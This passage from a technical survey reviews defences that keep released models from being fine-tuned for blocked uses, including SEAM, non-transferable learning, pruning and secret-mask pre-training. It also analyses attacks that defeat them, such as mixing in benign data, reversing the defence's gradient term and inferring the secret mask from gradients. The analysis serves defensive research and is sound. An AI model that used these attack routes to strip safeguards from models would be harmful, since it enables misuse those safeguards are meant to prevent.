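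The results on a larger encoder, a vision transformer from Facebook, were less consistent. The attacker's accuracy on military vehicles was 21.6% when the defender had labels, 18.2% without them and 29.3% with only a description. Labels gave much weaker protection on some other datasets. When the defender used them to block MNIST, the attacker still reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 92.1% using the original encoder.

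### Only permitted data

A defender who has neither examples nor a description of the misuse can treat everything outside the permitted domain as blocked. The source-only version of NTL, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, generates images near the permitted domain to stand in for everything else.

It starts with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images from random noise and a chosen label, and a discriminator judges whether an image is real and which class it belongs to. Once the generator can imitate permitted images, Wang and colleagues freeze the discriminator and train the generator further to minimise

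$$-\min(\delta,\ \text{MMD}) + L_{\text{class}}$$

The MMD is the distance between real and generated images in the discriminator's features, and training rewards increases in that distance only up to $\delta$. $L_{\text{class}}$ is the discriminator's classification loss, which keeps a generated seven recognisable as a seven. Without it, the generator could increase the distance by producing meaningless noise. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to get images at five distances.

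These images might all differ from the originals in the same way, because gradient descent takes the steepest route each time. The method therefore divides the generator into equal parts and freezes more parts for each new direction, so that training has to change the images in a different way. Wang and colleagues used four directions. Their description, taken literally, would freeze the whole generator for the fourth, so their implementation presumably differs. Ordinary NTL training then uses all the generated images as the blocked domain.

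The next table compares this version with the standard one, which trains on labelled images from the blocked domain. The figures for blocked domains are averages over the four other digit datasets.

| Permitted domain | Permitted: ordinary network, source-only NTL | Blocked: standard NTL | Blocked: source-only NTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9%, 98.9% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| USPS | 99.8%, 98.9% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
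| SVHN | 89.5%, 88.0% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| MNIST-M | 91.3%, 89.1% | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Synthetic digits | 97.2%, 96.9% | 9.6% | 20.2% |

The source-only version did about as well as the standard one on four of the five datasets, without training on any of the blocked ones. The exception was the network for synthetic digits, which still classified 39.2% of MNIST correctly, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary network. All these figures are for networks as released. An attacker who fine-tuned them on blocked images would probably get much higher accuracy, since attackers defeated standard NTL this way.

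The wide boundary could also cause problems for legitimate users, because the network learns to fail on the nearest generated images, which differ only a little from permitted ones. If a post office bought a new scanner, for example, the network might fail on the post office's own envelopes. Standard NTL already made classifiers less accurate on noisy permitted images, and blocking the permitted domain's closest neighbours could make this worse.

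Wang and colleagues also used source-only training to make a network work only on permitted images that carry an added pattern. The owner adds a faint pattern to the permitted images and trains the network to classify them correctly, but to fail on the same images without the pattern and on generated images with or without it. With MNIST permitted, the network classified 98.5% of patterned MNIST digits correctly and averaged 13.0% on everything else. The highest accuracy on blocked images was 42.7%, when a network trained for MNIST-M was tested on MNIST digits with the pattern. The pattern works much like ModelLock's artistic style, but the network is also trained to reject patterned images from outside the permitted domain.

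CUTI's version for unknown domains also relies on synthetic images. *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) instead adapts distributionally robust optimisation, which normally prepares a classifier for unfamiliar data by training it on the least favourable reweighting of the examples it has. Domain-specified optimisation (DSO) uses the same technique with wrong labels, so that the classifier becomes reliably inaccurate on unfamiliar data.

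The *Appendix of Domain Specified Optimization* (2023) gives the objective for a batch of permitted images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and wrong labels $\tilde y_i$:

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + K\,\sup_{U}\sum_i U_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde y_i\big)$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss on the wrong labels, with weights $U_i$ chosen to make it as large as possible while staying within a set distance of equal weights. $K$ controls the strength of this term. Suppose four images have wrong-label losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6. With equal weights the average is 3, but with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 it is 4.1. Training then concentrates on the fourth image, where the network is furthest from predicting the wrong label.

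DSO doesn't require training an image generator, but reweighting can only change the proportions of images the defender already has. No mixture of MNIST digits contains a photographed house number, so the method depends on the model also giving wrong answers to images unlike any in training. The two terms also train the model to give different answers to the same images. The developers use separate batches for them to stabilise training, but this doesn't remove the conflict.

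Wang and colleagues also developed a version for defenders with partial access to the blocked domain. It alters the network's predictions on images from that domain instead of reweighting. They report that both versions outperformed rival methods on six image benchmarks.

### Harms left out of SEAM's training

A language model's defender will usually have examples of some harms but not all. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM in this situation by training Llama-2-7B against seven of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails and attacking it with examples from the other seven. Each cell in the table gives harmfulness, then the benchmark average. The third column repeats the results of the main test, where the defender had examples from every category.

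| Learning rate | Undefended | SEAM, all categories | SEAM, seven categories withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 27.1 / 51.9 | 2.6 / 47.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 78.5 / 50.2 | 3.1 / 42.7 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 79.2 / 49.1 | 5.5 / 39.3 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.2 / 25.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

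At the four higher learning rates, harmfulness stayed between 0 and 1.5, and general ability declined as the attack got stronger. At $1\times10^{-4}$ the model lost less ability than in the main test, but it still didn't become harmful. This suggests that harmful answers on different subjects have enough in common for protection on some subjects to extend to others.

The weakest attack succeeded by the paper's criterion (harmfulness above 10 and a benchmark average above 30), but Wang and colleagues conclude that SEAM remains effective in unseen domains. The breach was small, and the same attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness only to 27.1. However, the SEAM model kept nearly all its general ability after the attack.

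The weak attack may have done better because it didn't trigger the collapse, leaving only unlearning and refusals to stop it. SEAM had trained both on only the other seven categories. The opposed gradients apparently carried over better to new harms.

All 14 categories come from one dataset, BeaverTails, so the attacker's questions and answers probably resembled the defender's in style and format. Detailed laboratory protocols or working computer code might differ much more from the training examples than one BeaverTails category does from another.

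### A boundary that is too narrow or too wide

MNIST and USPS both contain handwritten digits, and EncoderLock made opposite errors on the two datasets. In both tests below, Ding and colleagues used labelled data and measured accuracy by training new heads.

| Permitted domain | Blocked domain | Accuracy on blocked domain | Neighbour | Accuracy on neighbour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
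| Synthetic digits | MNIST | 11.9% | USPS | 93.6%, 90.4% |
| SVHN | USPS | 19.7% | MNIST | 95.3%, 12.0% |

If the defender of the first encoder wanted to stop it from reading any handwriting, the block was too narrow, because an attacker could still use the encoder on envelopes. The second encoder's block also ruined it for other handwritten digits, which was too broad if its defender wanted to block only envelopes. The training data were of the same kind in both cases, and the objective did not specify how far the block should extend.

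A closely related domain can also be hard to separate from the permitted one. With MNIST permitted, EncoderLock reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100's photographs to 1.2%, about the level of guessing. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy fell only to 32.0%. Based on features from an independent network, EMNIST's similarity to MNIST was 0.94, while CIFAR-100's was 0.45.

But similarity doesn't fully predict whether a block will work. *Authorize-on-Demand* (2026) gives results for standard NTL on Office-31, which includes pictures of office objects from a webcam and from a DSLR camera. With DSLR pictures permitted and webcam pictures blocked, NTL lowered accuracy on the webcam pictures from 98.8% to 8.8%. With the roles reversed, accuracy on the DSLR pictures fell only from 92.5% to 91.3%. Both tests used the same two domains, so the difference must have depended on something other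 than similarity, such as which domain had to keep working or random variation in training. A defender with no DSLR pictures to test on would not have noticed that the block had failed.

The military test shows how a wide boundary can affect a use that the defender never considered. Ding and colleagues also tested the encoders on ordinary vehicles, animals, and pictures of weapons from a video game. All five versions of the defence damaged weapon classification more than the other two tasks, so a block on tanks would also have prevented a legitimate use, such as a games company sorting its own artwork. Maps of which parts of an image influenced the encoder suggest that it originally recognised tanks partly by their gun barrels, and that the defence made it rely less on them. This had little effect on telling a bus from a saloon car, but it made rifles harder to distinguish.

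A defender can avoid drawing this boundary by blocking adaptation to every new domain, but then legitimate users can't adapt the model either unless the defender gives them a way around the block.

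## Pruning and private masks, 2024 to 2026: restricting adaptation through network structure

SOPHON and SEAM search for weight values that are hard to train further, without changing the network's structure. A defender can also control which weights the network has, or which of them take part in its original training. Non-transferable pruning deletes weights so that a classifier adapts badly to a chosen domain. Private-mask pre-training is meant to hinder adaptation to every domain, so it needs no examples of misuse.

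### Deleting weights that help the blocked domain

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller. Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, pruned a classifier trained on USPS digits and found that heavily pruned versions adapted worse to other digit datasets, although light pruning sometimes helped. Simply deleting the smallest weights also badly damaged accuracy on the permitted domain. Their method, NTP, therefore trains on both domains while it prunes, and minimises

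$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{perm}} - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_{\text{block}}) + \gamma F$$

The first two terms come from NTL, and a network can satisfy them just by scrambling its labels. The third term is meant to prevent this by mixing up the blocked classes in the features themselves:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c \lVert m_c - m\rVert}{\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert z_i - m_c\rVert}$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature list of image $i$, $m_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $m$ is the average of those class averages. The ratio, based on Fisher discriminant analysis, is large when the classes are far apart and the images within each class have similar features. Suppose two cats have feature values of 0 and 2, and two dogs have 8 and 10. The class averages are 1 and 9, and $F = 8/4 = 2$. If training changes the cats' values to 1 and 9 and the dogs' to 2 and 8, both averages are 5, $F = 0$, and no single cut-off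 can separate cats from dogs.

But $F$ is also zero if the cats have values of 0 and 10 and both dogs have 5, and a new head could easily learn that pattern. Ding and colleagues prove that some network minimises $F$ and makes two equally common classes indistinguishable, but they don't prove that training will find it.

To choose the weights to delete, NTP keeps a sparse copy $Z$ of the weights $W$ and a running total $U$ of the differences between them. It repeats three steps, a procedure known as ADMM:

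1. Train $W$ to lower $\mathcal{L}$, with a penalty for moving away from $Z - U$.
2. Set $Z$ to $W + U$, with every entry moved towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.02, then 0.05 becomes 0.03 and 0.01 becomes exactly 0.
3. Add $W - Z$ to $U$.

A weight tends to survive pruning only if the objective keeps pulling it away from zero. Weights that help only with the blocked domain should therefore be pruned, along with those that help with neither domain. By default, pruning stops when the loss settles or when 99% of the weights are zero. The defender uses a tenth of the data from each domain.

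### What an average of −0.54 means

Pre-training usually helps most when an attacker has little data, so a test at one sample size can mislead. Ding and colleagues fine-tune the protected network and train a second network from random weights, using samples of different sizes, and plot each network's accuracy against the logarithm of the sample size. Their measure, the area under the sample-wise learning curve (SLC-AUC), is the area between the two curves. It is positive if the released weights help the attacker and negative if random weights would be better.

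These invented figures show how it works.

| Blocked images | Protected network | From scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 40% | −0.20 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 70% | −0.20 |
| 10,000 | 85% | 90% | −0.05 |

With base-10 logarithms, each tenfold increase in data has a width of 1. The area is −0.20 for the first interval and −0.125 for the second, or about −0.33 in total. This is an average gap of 16 points.

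Ding and colleagues report an average SLC-AUC of −0.54. The accuracy gap this represents depends on the base of the logarithm and the range of sample sizes, which the definition doesn't specify. Over a thousandfold range, −0.54 would be an average gap of 18 points with base-10 logarithms and 8 points with natural ones. In both cases, the attacker would usually do better to train from scratch.

The figure is also hard to reproduce from the published tables. Across the 20 pairs of digit datasets, pruning's scores average about −0.40 on a VGG-11 network and −1.12 on a ResNet-18. On VGG-11, NTL averages 1.04 and its successor CUTI averages 1.27, so pruning resisted fine-tuning far better than either.

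An average can hide the cases where the defence fails. On VGG-11, the score was about 0.5 in both directions between SVHN's house numbers and synthetic digits, so the released weights still helped the attacker. The score of −1.56 with SVHN permitted and USPS blocked doesn't make up for a failure elsewhere, because the attacker can always train from scratch. Counting every negative score as zero raises the VGG-11 average from −0.40 to 0.06, which describes the attacker's benefit more accurately and is still much better than NTL's 1.04.

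Ding and colleagues attacked the networks at three learning rates, with MNIST permitted and a tenth of USPS available to the attacker. The best rate gave 32% accuracy on the pruned network, 79% on NTL and 96% on CUTI. But the attacker made only 30 passes over several hundred images in batches of 256, or roughly a hundred updates. SOPHON also looked unbreakable after about that many. A network with most of its weights at zero may just learn slowly at first, and an attacker could refill the zeros with small random values before training.

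Results on larger photographs were weaker. Ding and colleagues used ImageNette and ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds, and removed 80% of the weights. With ImageWoof as the permitted task, the pruned network still reached 68.7% accuracy on ImageNette, compared with 83.3% for a network trained on ImageNette directly. Its accuracy on ImageWoof fell from 64.8% to 58.6%.

### MAP: pruning without the permitted data

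A company that protects a model may no longer have its training data, particularly if the data were private. *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) freezes the trained weights and learns only a binary mask that keeps or deletes each one. The method is based on the hypothesis that some weights matter only for particular domains.

When the defender had labelled data from both domains, the mask lowered accuracy on blocked digits by an average of 51.6 points without lowering accuracy on permitted ones. NTL achieved about the same result. In the source-free version, the defender has only unlabelled blocked images, and a generator guided by the trained network produces substitutes for the permitted ones. The data-free version generates substitutes for both domains.

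| Method | Loss of permitted accuracy | Loss of blocked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NTL, source-free | 66.5 points | 45.1 points |
| CUTI, source-free | 84.7 points | 53.1 points |
| MAP, source-free | 8.7 points | 24.0 points |
| MAP, data-free | 5.4 points | 16.1 points |

NTL and CUTI ruined the network when they had to rely on generated images. MAP preserved it but often did little to lower accuracy on the blocked data. With MNIST-M permitted and MNIST blocked, the source-free version of MAP lowered MNIST accuracy only from 97.6% to 93.3%.

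Peng and colleagues summarise each result by dividing the percentage lost on the permitted domain by the percentage lost on the blocked one, so lower is better. The ratio can be low even when the defence has little effect. The data-free network for USPS, for example, scored 0.03 although it lost only 8.8 points on the blocked domains.

All these figures are for networks as released. MAP leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so fine-tuning seems likely to restore much of the lost ability, but the main experiments don't test this. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* describes robustness to attack as an often overlooked part of this research.

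### Private-mask pre-training

Anyone who opens a pruned network can see which weights are zero. Private-mask pre-training (PMP), which Wang, Li and colleagues proposed in their 2026 work on foundation models, releases every weight but keeps the mask secret. It builds the restriction in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model.

Training has three stages:

1. Train the whole network briefly and find a subset of weights, 70% of the total by default, that emerges early and then stays stable.
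2. Continue pre-training on that subset only. If the mask $M$ is 1 for a chosen weight and 0 for any other, each update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(M \odot \nabla\mathcal{L})$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
3. Release all the weights, including the 30% left out of the second stage, without the mask.

The first stage relies on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a smaller one that could do about as well if trained alone. An authorised user receives the mask and fine-tunes only the weights it selects. Everyone else has to update all the network's weights or guess which ones to leave unchanged.

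### Why updating the other weights should do damage

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that pre-training leaves the loss fairly flat in the directions it explored and steep in the others. Suppose an attacker's update has a part $\delta_M$ on the trained weights and a part $\delta_F$ on the frozen ones. If each group has a single curvature, $h_M$ or $h_F$, and the groups don't interact, the pre-training loss changes by about

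$$g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h_M\lVert\delta_M\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_F\lVert\delta_F\rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ the whole update. If $h_M = 1$, $h_F = 100$ and both parts have length 0.1, the trained weights add 0.005 to the loss and the frozen ones add 0.5. Gradient descent also becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. The attacker's rate would have to stay below 0.02, while someone with the mask could go up to 2.

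The argument depends on $h_F$ being much larger than $h_M$, and leaving weights out of training doesn't guarantee this. If the mask picks out the weights that matter most, as lottery tickets normally do, the remaining weights should matter less, which is why pruning works, and changing them might do little harm.

To support the assumption, Wang, Li and colleagues moved the trained model's weights along two random directions. The loss stayed low when they moved only the chosen weights and rose sharply when they moved all the weights. This is evidence of a difference in curvature, but fine-tuning follows gradients, not random directions. An attacker who wants a classifier also doesn't care if the pre-training loss rises, as long as the classifier works.

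Two other results fit the curvature explanation less well. First, on a test input, most of the near-zero gradients belonged to the frozen weights, so plain gradient descent would barely move those weights. AdamW would move them further, so the protection may depend on the optimiser. Second, a random mask of the same size hindered fine-tuning less than the early, stable mask, although it freezes many important weights and so might be expected to create more steep directions. The curvature argument doesn't yet explain PMP, though PMP could still work for some other reason.

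Steep curvature would not stop every optimiser either. Rosati and colleagues found that Sophia and AdaHessian, which adjust their steps to the curvature, were often better than Adam at undoing earlier defences.

### TinyLlama before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Li and colleagues pre-trained two small language models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, with and without PMP, and tested them on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The table shows TinyLlama's results. "Most common answer" is the score for giving that answer every time.

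| Task | Most common answer | Released: ordinary, PMP | Fully fine-tuned: ordinary, PMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 50.9% | 50.7%, 50.8% | 83.1%, 76.0% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 50.5% | 50.6%, 50.7% | 79.4%, 63.8% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 63.2% | 36.8%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 78.2% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 35.4% | 36.8%, 32.8% | 71.2%, 59.5% |
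| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 68.4% | 31.6%, 40.2% | 71.3%, 69.4% |
| RTE (a smaller version of MNLI's task) | 52.7% | 52.7%, 53.8% | 54.2%, 46.6% |

PMP lowered the fine-tuned score on every task, but it didn't make the model non-fine-tunable in SOPHON's sense. On SST-2, fine-tuning raised the protected model's score by 25 points, compared with 32 for the ordinary model, so the attacker kept more than three quarters of the gain. PMP's best result in the table was on QNLI, where the attacker still kept almost half of the gain. Results with LoRA were similar. The model scored 72.1% on SST-2 and 62.5% on QNLI with PMP, compared with 80.6% and 78.7% without it.

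The released models perform at about chance, which undermines the claim that PMP preserves their ability. Wang, Li and colleagues point to higher scores for the released models on MRPC and on CoLA, a grammar test, where PMP raised accuracy from 37.0% to 63.7%. Both scores are below what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. PMP probably just changed which answer the model favoured, and neither model had much ability to lose on these tasks.

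Very short pre-training could explain this. It ran for 20,000 updates of 32 sequences each, on a single GPU. Even if every sequence filled TinyLlama's 2,048-token window, the total would be 1.3 billion tokens, little more than one for each of its 1.1 billion weights. Developers normally use many times more. Longer training might strengthen PMP's effect by concentrating more of the model's knowledge in the chosen weights, but it might also give attackers better features to adapt.

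The GPT-2 results add little evidence that PMP prevents adaptation, because the ordinary version learned almost nothing from full fine-tuning. It reached only 51.2% on QNLI and 36.4% on MNLI.

Wang, Li and colleagues also varied the attack on PMP, and the protected model did worse than the ordinary one at all three learning rates and every number of passes they tried. But they did not include a network trained from scratch for comparison. SST-2 has tens of thousands of labelled training examples, and a new network might reach 76% by training on them alone. If so, the protected weights would give an attacker little help on that task, and PMP would be more successful than it appears from the table.

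### Whether the released weights reveal the mask

The mask stays secret only as long as nobody can work it out from the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues consider an attacker who measures gradients on the released model. They argue that the gradients of trained and frozen weights overlap too much for the attacker to reliably tell which weights were frozen, if the attacker doesn't know the proportion of frozen weights or the usual size of the gradients in each group.

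An attacker who has read the paper knows that the default proportion is 30%. The plot that shows the overlap leaves out gradients close to zero, which are the most useful clue because they belong mostly to frozen weights. An obvious first attempt would be to average gradients over many inputs and freeze the weights with the smallest ones. The attacker wouldn't need a perfect mask, because each frozen weight they identified would remove some of the harmful movement. The gradient plot isn't enough to rule this attack out, and how well it works would have to be tested.

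### Who can still adapt the model

PMP also hinders harmless adaptation, so it is better suited to owners who want to sell the right to adapt a model than to those who want to release it for general use.

With the mask, authorised fine-tuning of TinyLlama matched or beat unauthorised fine-tuning on every task. The largest improvements were on CoLA, QQP, MNLI and STS-B, a sentence-similarity task. On tasks where the two matched, a customer would gain nothing by buying the mask. The comparison omits the ordinary model, so it doesn't show whether authorised users recover all the performance lost to PMP. A TinyLlama mask with one bit per weight would be under 140 megabytes, so a customer could easily share it.

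Another defence makes all adaptation harder without a secret mask. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) presents DLR-Lock, which replaces each of a language model's feed-forward blocks with a much deeper stack of thin layers that computes nearly the same function. Training needs more memory than ordinary use because it has to store every layer's results to calculate gradients, so the extra layers increase the memory needed for fine-tuning. For example, a block that handles lists of 1,024 numbers might have 9.4 million weights. Layers with an inner width of 64 have about 131,000 weights each, so 72 of them use the same number of weights as the original block, and fine-tuning has to store results from all 72. Legitimate users who fine-tune the model need this extra memory too, as Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge, but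 attackers can't avoid it by choosing different harmful data.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, use a secret in the weights for a different purpose, which is to unlock extra abilities. Their tiered language models work normally as released, and a key rearranges about 5% of the weights, for example by swapping attention heads between layers. They pre-train both arrangements together on public data, then train only the rearranged model on the private material, penalizing changes to the public one.

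In a model with 650 million weights, the keyed version learned Spanish while the public version did not improve at it. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and recalled none without it. El Feghali and colleagues pre-trained on 100 tokens per weight, which makes this a more convincing test than PMP's of whether the public model stays useful.

But a tiered model only withholds what its developer added. Someone with their own Spanish text can still fine-tune the public version on it. Withholding may be enough to protect licensed data that nobody else has, but it protects much less against misuse when the attacker can supply the training examples.

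## What happens when the attacker knows the mechanism

Unlike private-mask pre-training, SOPHON and the collapse methods don't rely on a secret. Their objectives, default settings and often their code are public, so an attacker can find out what kind of fine-tuning a defence was designed to counter and use a different kind. In most published tests, though, the attacker behaves much as the defender assumed.

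### What a fair test has to vary

When a fine-tuning attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attacker chose poor settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much the settings matter in attacks on language models that had gone through unlearning. Attacks with too low a learning rate recovered nothing, and attacks with too high a rate destroyed the model. The optimiser mattered even more, and three of the five settings were too weak to count as attacks. A defence tested against only those three would have looked unbreakable. Two of SEAM's eleven standard attacks used plain gradient descent and may also have been too weak.

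In the same experiments, attackers who had the forgotten examples recovered far more than attackers who had only indirect substitutes.

Changing only the learning rate can overturn a result. Rosati and colleagues compared their own method with ten earlier defences against relearning, and all ten failed under ordinary fine-tuning at some learning rate. Seemingly irrelevant details can also change the outcome. Zloczower and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which a different random seed, training program or prompt template reversed the original conclusions about RepNoise and TAR.

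The length of the attack also needs checking. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a test from research on adversarial inputs. The experimenter doubles the number of attack steps and confirms that the attack does no better.

A fair test also has to measure how much capability the model loses in the attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) runs an automatic search of 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. It keeps the most harmful result among those that lose no more than a tenth of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search can select a model that has lost much of its capability. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, for example, cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The limit is especially useful for testing self-degrading models, because the search then looks for a model that is both harmful and capable, which is the outcome the defender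 wants to prevent.

*DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical knowledge during pre-training, uses a measure that combines several of these requirements. It counts the tokens of medical text an attacker needs to bring the protected model level with one trained on unfiltered data, using whichever learning rate and schedule get there soonest. It then divides that count by the count for a model protected only by filtering out medical documents. If the attacker needs 100 million tokens to overcome filtering alone and 300 million to overcome the full method, the score is 3.

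Few papers on fine-tuning defences report results that are this easy to compare. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists the longest attacks in earlier work, but notes that models, data, batch sizes and other settings differ, so a thousand steps in one paper may be a much weaker attack than a thousand in another. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Outside testers report that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

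### SEAM's own adaptive tests

Wang and colleagues, who developed SEAM, went further than most inventors by trying several ways to get around their own defence. They ran all the tests on Llama-2-7B. For each kind of attack, the table gives the result with the highest harmfulness, followed by the benchmark average, which was about 51 before any attack.

| Attack | Undefended model | SEAM model |
|---|---|---|
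| Harmless data with a 20% share of harmful examples | 76.6 / 51.5 | 9.5 / 50.8 |
| Penalty for doing worse on harmless data | 78.5 / 51.8 | 9.4 / 44.6 |
| Very low learning rate, 12,500 steps | – | 9.9 / 39.2 |
| LoRA applied to more of the network | – | 8.6 / 45.3 |
| SEAM's opposition term, reversed | – | 8.2 / 35.5 |
| Middle layers frozen | – | 6.7 / 42.5 |

None of these attacks succeeded by the paper's criterion, which requires a harmfulness score above 10. But three came within 0.6 points of that threshold, and five of the six would count as successes if the threshold were 8. The scores are still far below those of an undefended model, so SEAM made these attacks much less effective.

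The mixed-data test is the most realistic, because an attacker who wants a capable model has good reason to include ordinary material. The benchmark average was 50.9 before the attack and 50.8 after it, so the model didn't self-destruct and the attacker still had a fully working copy. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as "graceful utility degradation" that grows with the share of harmful data. The model's only protection was its resistance to learning harmful answers, which weakened as that share grew. Harmfulness was 4.0 with purely harmless data and 9.5 when a fifth of the data was harmful. The harmless data came from Alpaca, the collection SEAM had trained on.

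In the penalty test, the attacker fine-tunes on harmful data but adds a term that rewards good performance on Alpaca. As the weight on this term rose from 0 to 0.2, the undefended model's harmfulness fell from 77.5 to 65.7, as one would expect when two aims compete. The SEAM model's harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4, and its benchmark average rose from 42.7 to 44.6. Both changes favour the attacker, and the test did not include weights above 0.2. The figures may contain an error, because SEAM's harmfulness scores at the three middle settings (5.5, 5.5 and 9.1) are the same as in the mixed-data test, and the last scores in the two tests differ by only 0.1.

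The slow attacks give better evidence for the trap. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, a quarter of the lowest rate in the main test, the model still worked after 2,500 steps but had collapsed by 12,500. At $10^{-6}$ it still worked after 12,500 steps and had collapsed by 50,000. An attacker therefore can't avoid the collapse by taking more, smaller steps. However, harmfulness had reached 9.7 and 9.9 at the last measurements before the collapse, and it may have gone higher in the long gaps between measurements. Zloczower and colleagues measured their models at 21 points during each attack, and measuring that often here would have shown whether harmfulness rose further.

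The reversal test comes closest to a fully informed attacker. The attacker flips the sign of the term that SEAM used to set the gradients against each other and adds it to the harmful fine-tuning objective. This left the attacker with a less capable model. At a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, the benchmark average fell to 25.6, compared with 39.3 under the ordinary attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can't easily reverse the path that led it into the trap, but they tried only one weight on the reversed term.

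Two other tests lack a proper comparison. In one, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the attacker's gradients, and the model collapsed as before. They conclude that the defence works even if the attacker doesn't follow the harmful gradient exactly. But heavy noise might also ruin an undefended model, and they don't report results for one. In the test with frozen layers, the undefended model's scores are identical to those in the main experiment, where nothing was frozen. SEAM's low scores may therefore just mean that freezing those layers makes harmful fine-tuning less effective on any model.

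Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmless examples, 10,000 harmful ones, or an even mixture, making fifty passes each time. The original attack had used one five-hundredth as many examples. The benchmark average was 24.5 before the repairs and between 24.9 and 25.8 afterwards. Harmfulness stayed at 0.1 or below, so the model couldn't learn even the harmful answers it had seen fifty times. They think a full repair might take as many resources as training from scratch. They used only one learning rate, and a different one might work better. But few attackers would bother with repairs, since they would still have the intact original download.

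### How much the gradient trap rules out

SEAM depends on the claim that progress on harmful data has to damage everything else. To first order, this is true only if the harmful and harmless gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

Let $\bar g_h$ and $\bar g_b$ be the two gradients scaled to length 1, with cosine $c$ between them. A small change $d$ to the weights lowers a loss if its dot product with that loss's gradient is negative. For $d = -(\bar g_h + \bar g_b)$,

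$$g_h\cdot d = -(1+c)\,\lVert g_h\rVert, \qquad g_b\cdot d = -(1+c)\,\lVert g_b\rVert$$

Both are negative unless $c = -1$. With any weaker opposition, some direction improves the model on harmful and harmless data at once.

The earlier example with two weights had gradients $(5, 0)$ and $(-1.6, 1.2)$, with a cosine of −0.8. A step straight down the harmful gradient lowered the harmful loss by 0.25 and raised the harmless loss by 0.08. A step of the same length along $d$ lowers the harmful loss by about 0.08 and the harmless loss by about 0.03, so the attacker makes about a third of the progress without raising the harmless loss. In general, the attacker keeps a fraction $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ of the progress, which is a tenth when the cosine is −0.98. The attack therefore slows as the gradients become more opposed, but it is blocked only if they are exactly opposed.

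Exactly opposed gradients seem unachievable in practice. The gradients depend on the data, and the attacker's examples differ from the defender's. The gradients also change direction as the weights move, while SEAM trains them to be opposed only at the released weights. The slow attacks suggest that the damage continues far along the path that ordinary harmful fine-tuning takes through the weights, but they don't test other paths.

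The same calculation helps to explain the penalty test. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the harmless loss $L_b$, the attacker follows $g_h + \lambda g_b$, and a small step of size $\eta$ changes the harmless loss by

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\big(g_h\cdot g_b + \lambda\lVert g_b\rVert^2\big)$$

In the example this is $\eta\,(8 - 4\lambda)$, so the harmless loss rises whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. A weight of 0.2, the largest in the test, would remove only a tenth of the damage. In the real experiment, that weight removed about a quarter, or 1.9 of the 8.2 points the model otherwise lost. The result fits the analysis, but the penalty was probably too light for a serious attempt to escape the trap.

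Mixing benign examples into the harmful data works like the penalty, but with a larger weight. When a fifth of the examples are harmful, the average gradient is $0.2\,g_h + 0.8\,g_b$, which points the same way as a penalty with $\lambda = 4$. The SEAM model kept its general ability in that test, as the analysis predicts. It also stayed mostly harmless, but the attack lasted only 250 steps, and an attacker whose model hasn't lost any ability can keep training.

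### Tests by other researchers

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested a longer attack. They trained their own SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest film reviews. After twenty passes at a low learning rate, SEAM had almost no effect: the model gave harmful answers to 73.4% of the test questions, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. TAR did better, at 50.4%.

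This is a single result from a retrained version of the defence, and the setup may have put SEAM at a disadvantage. Llama-3.1-8B was already one of its weaker models in the inventors' tests, and Kuo and colleagues trained the defence on different harmful conversations from those the attacker used. They also don't report the model's general ability after this attack. Still, the attack was gentle and used mostly harmless data, and the first-order analysis suggests that such an attack would avoid the collapse.

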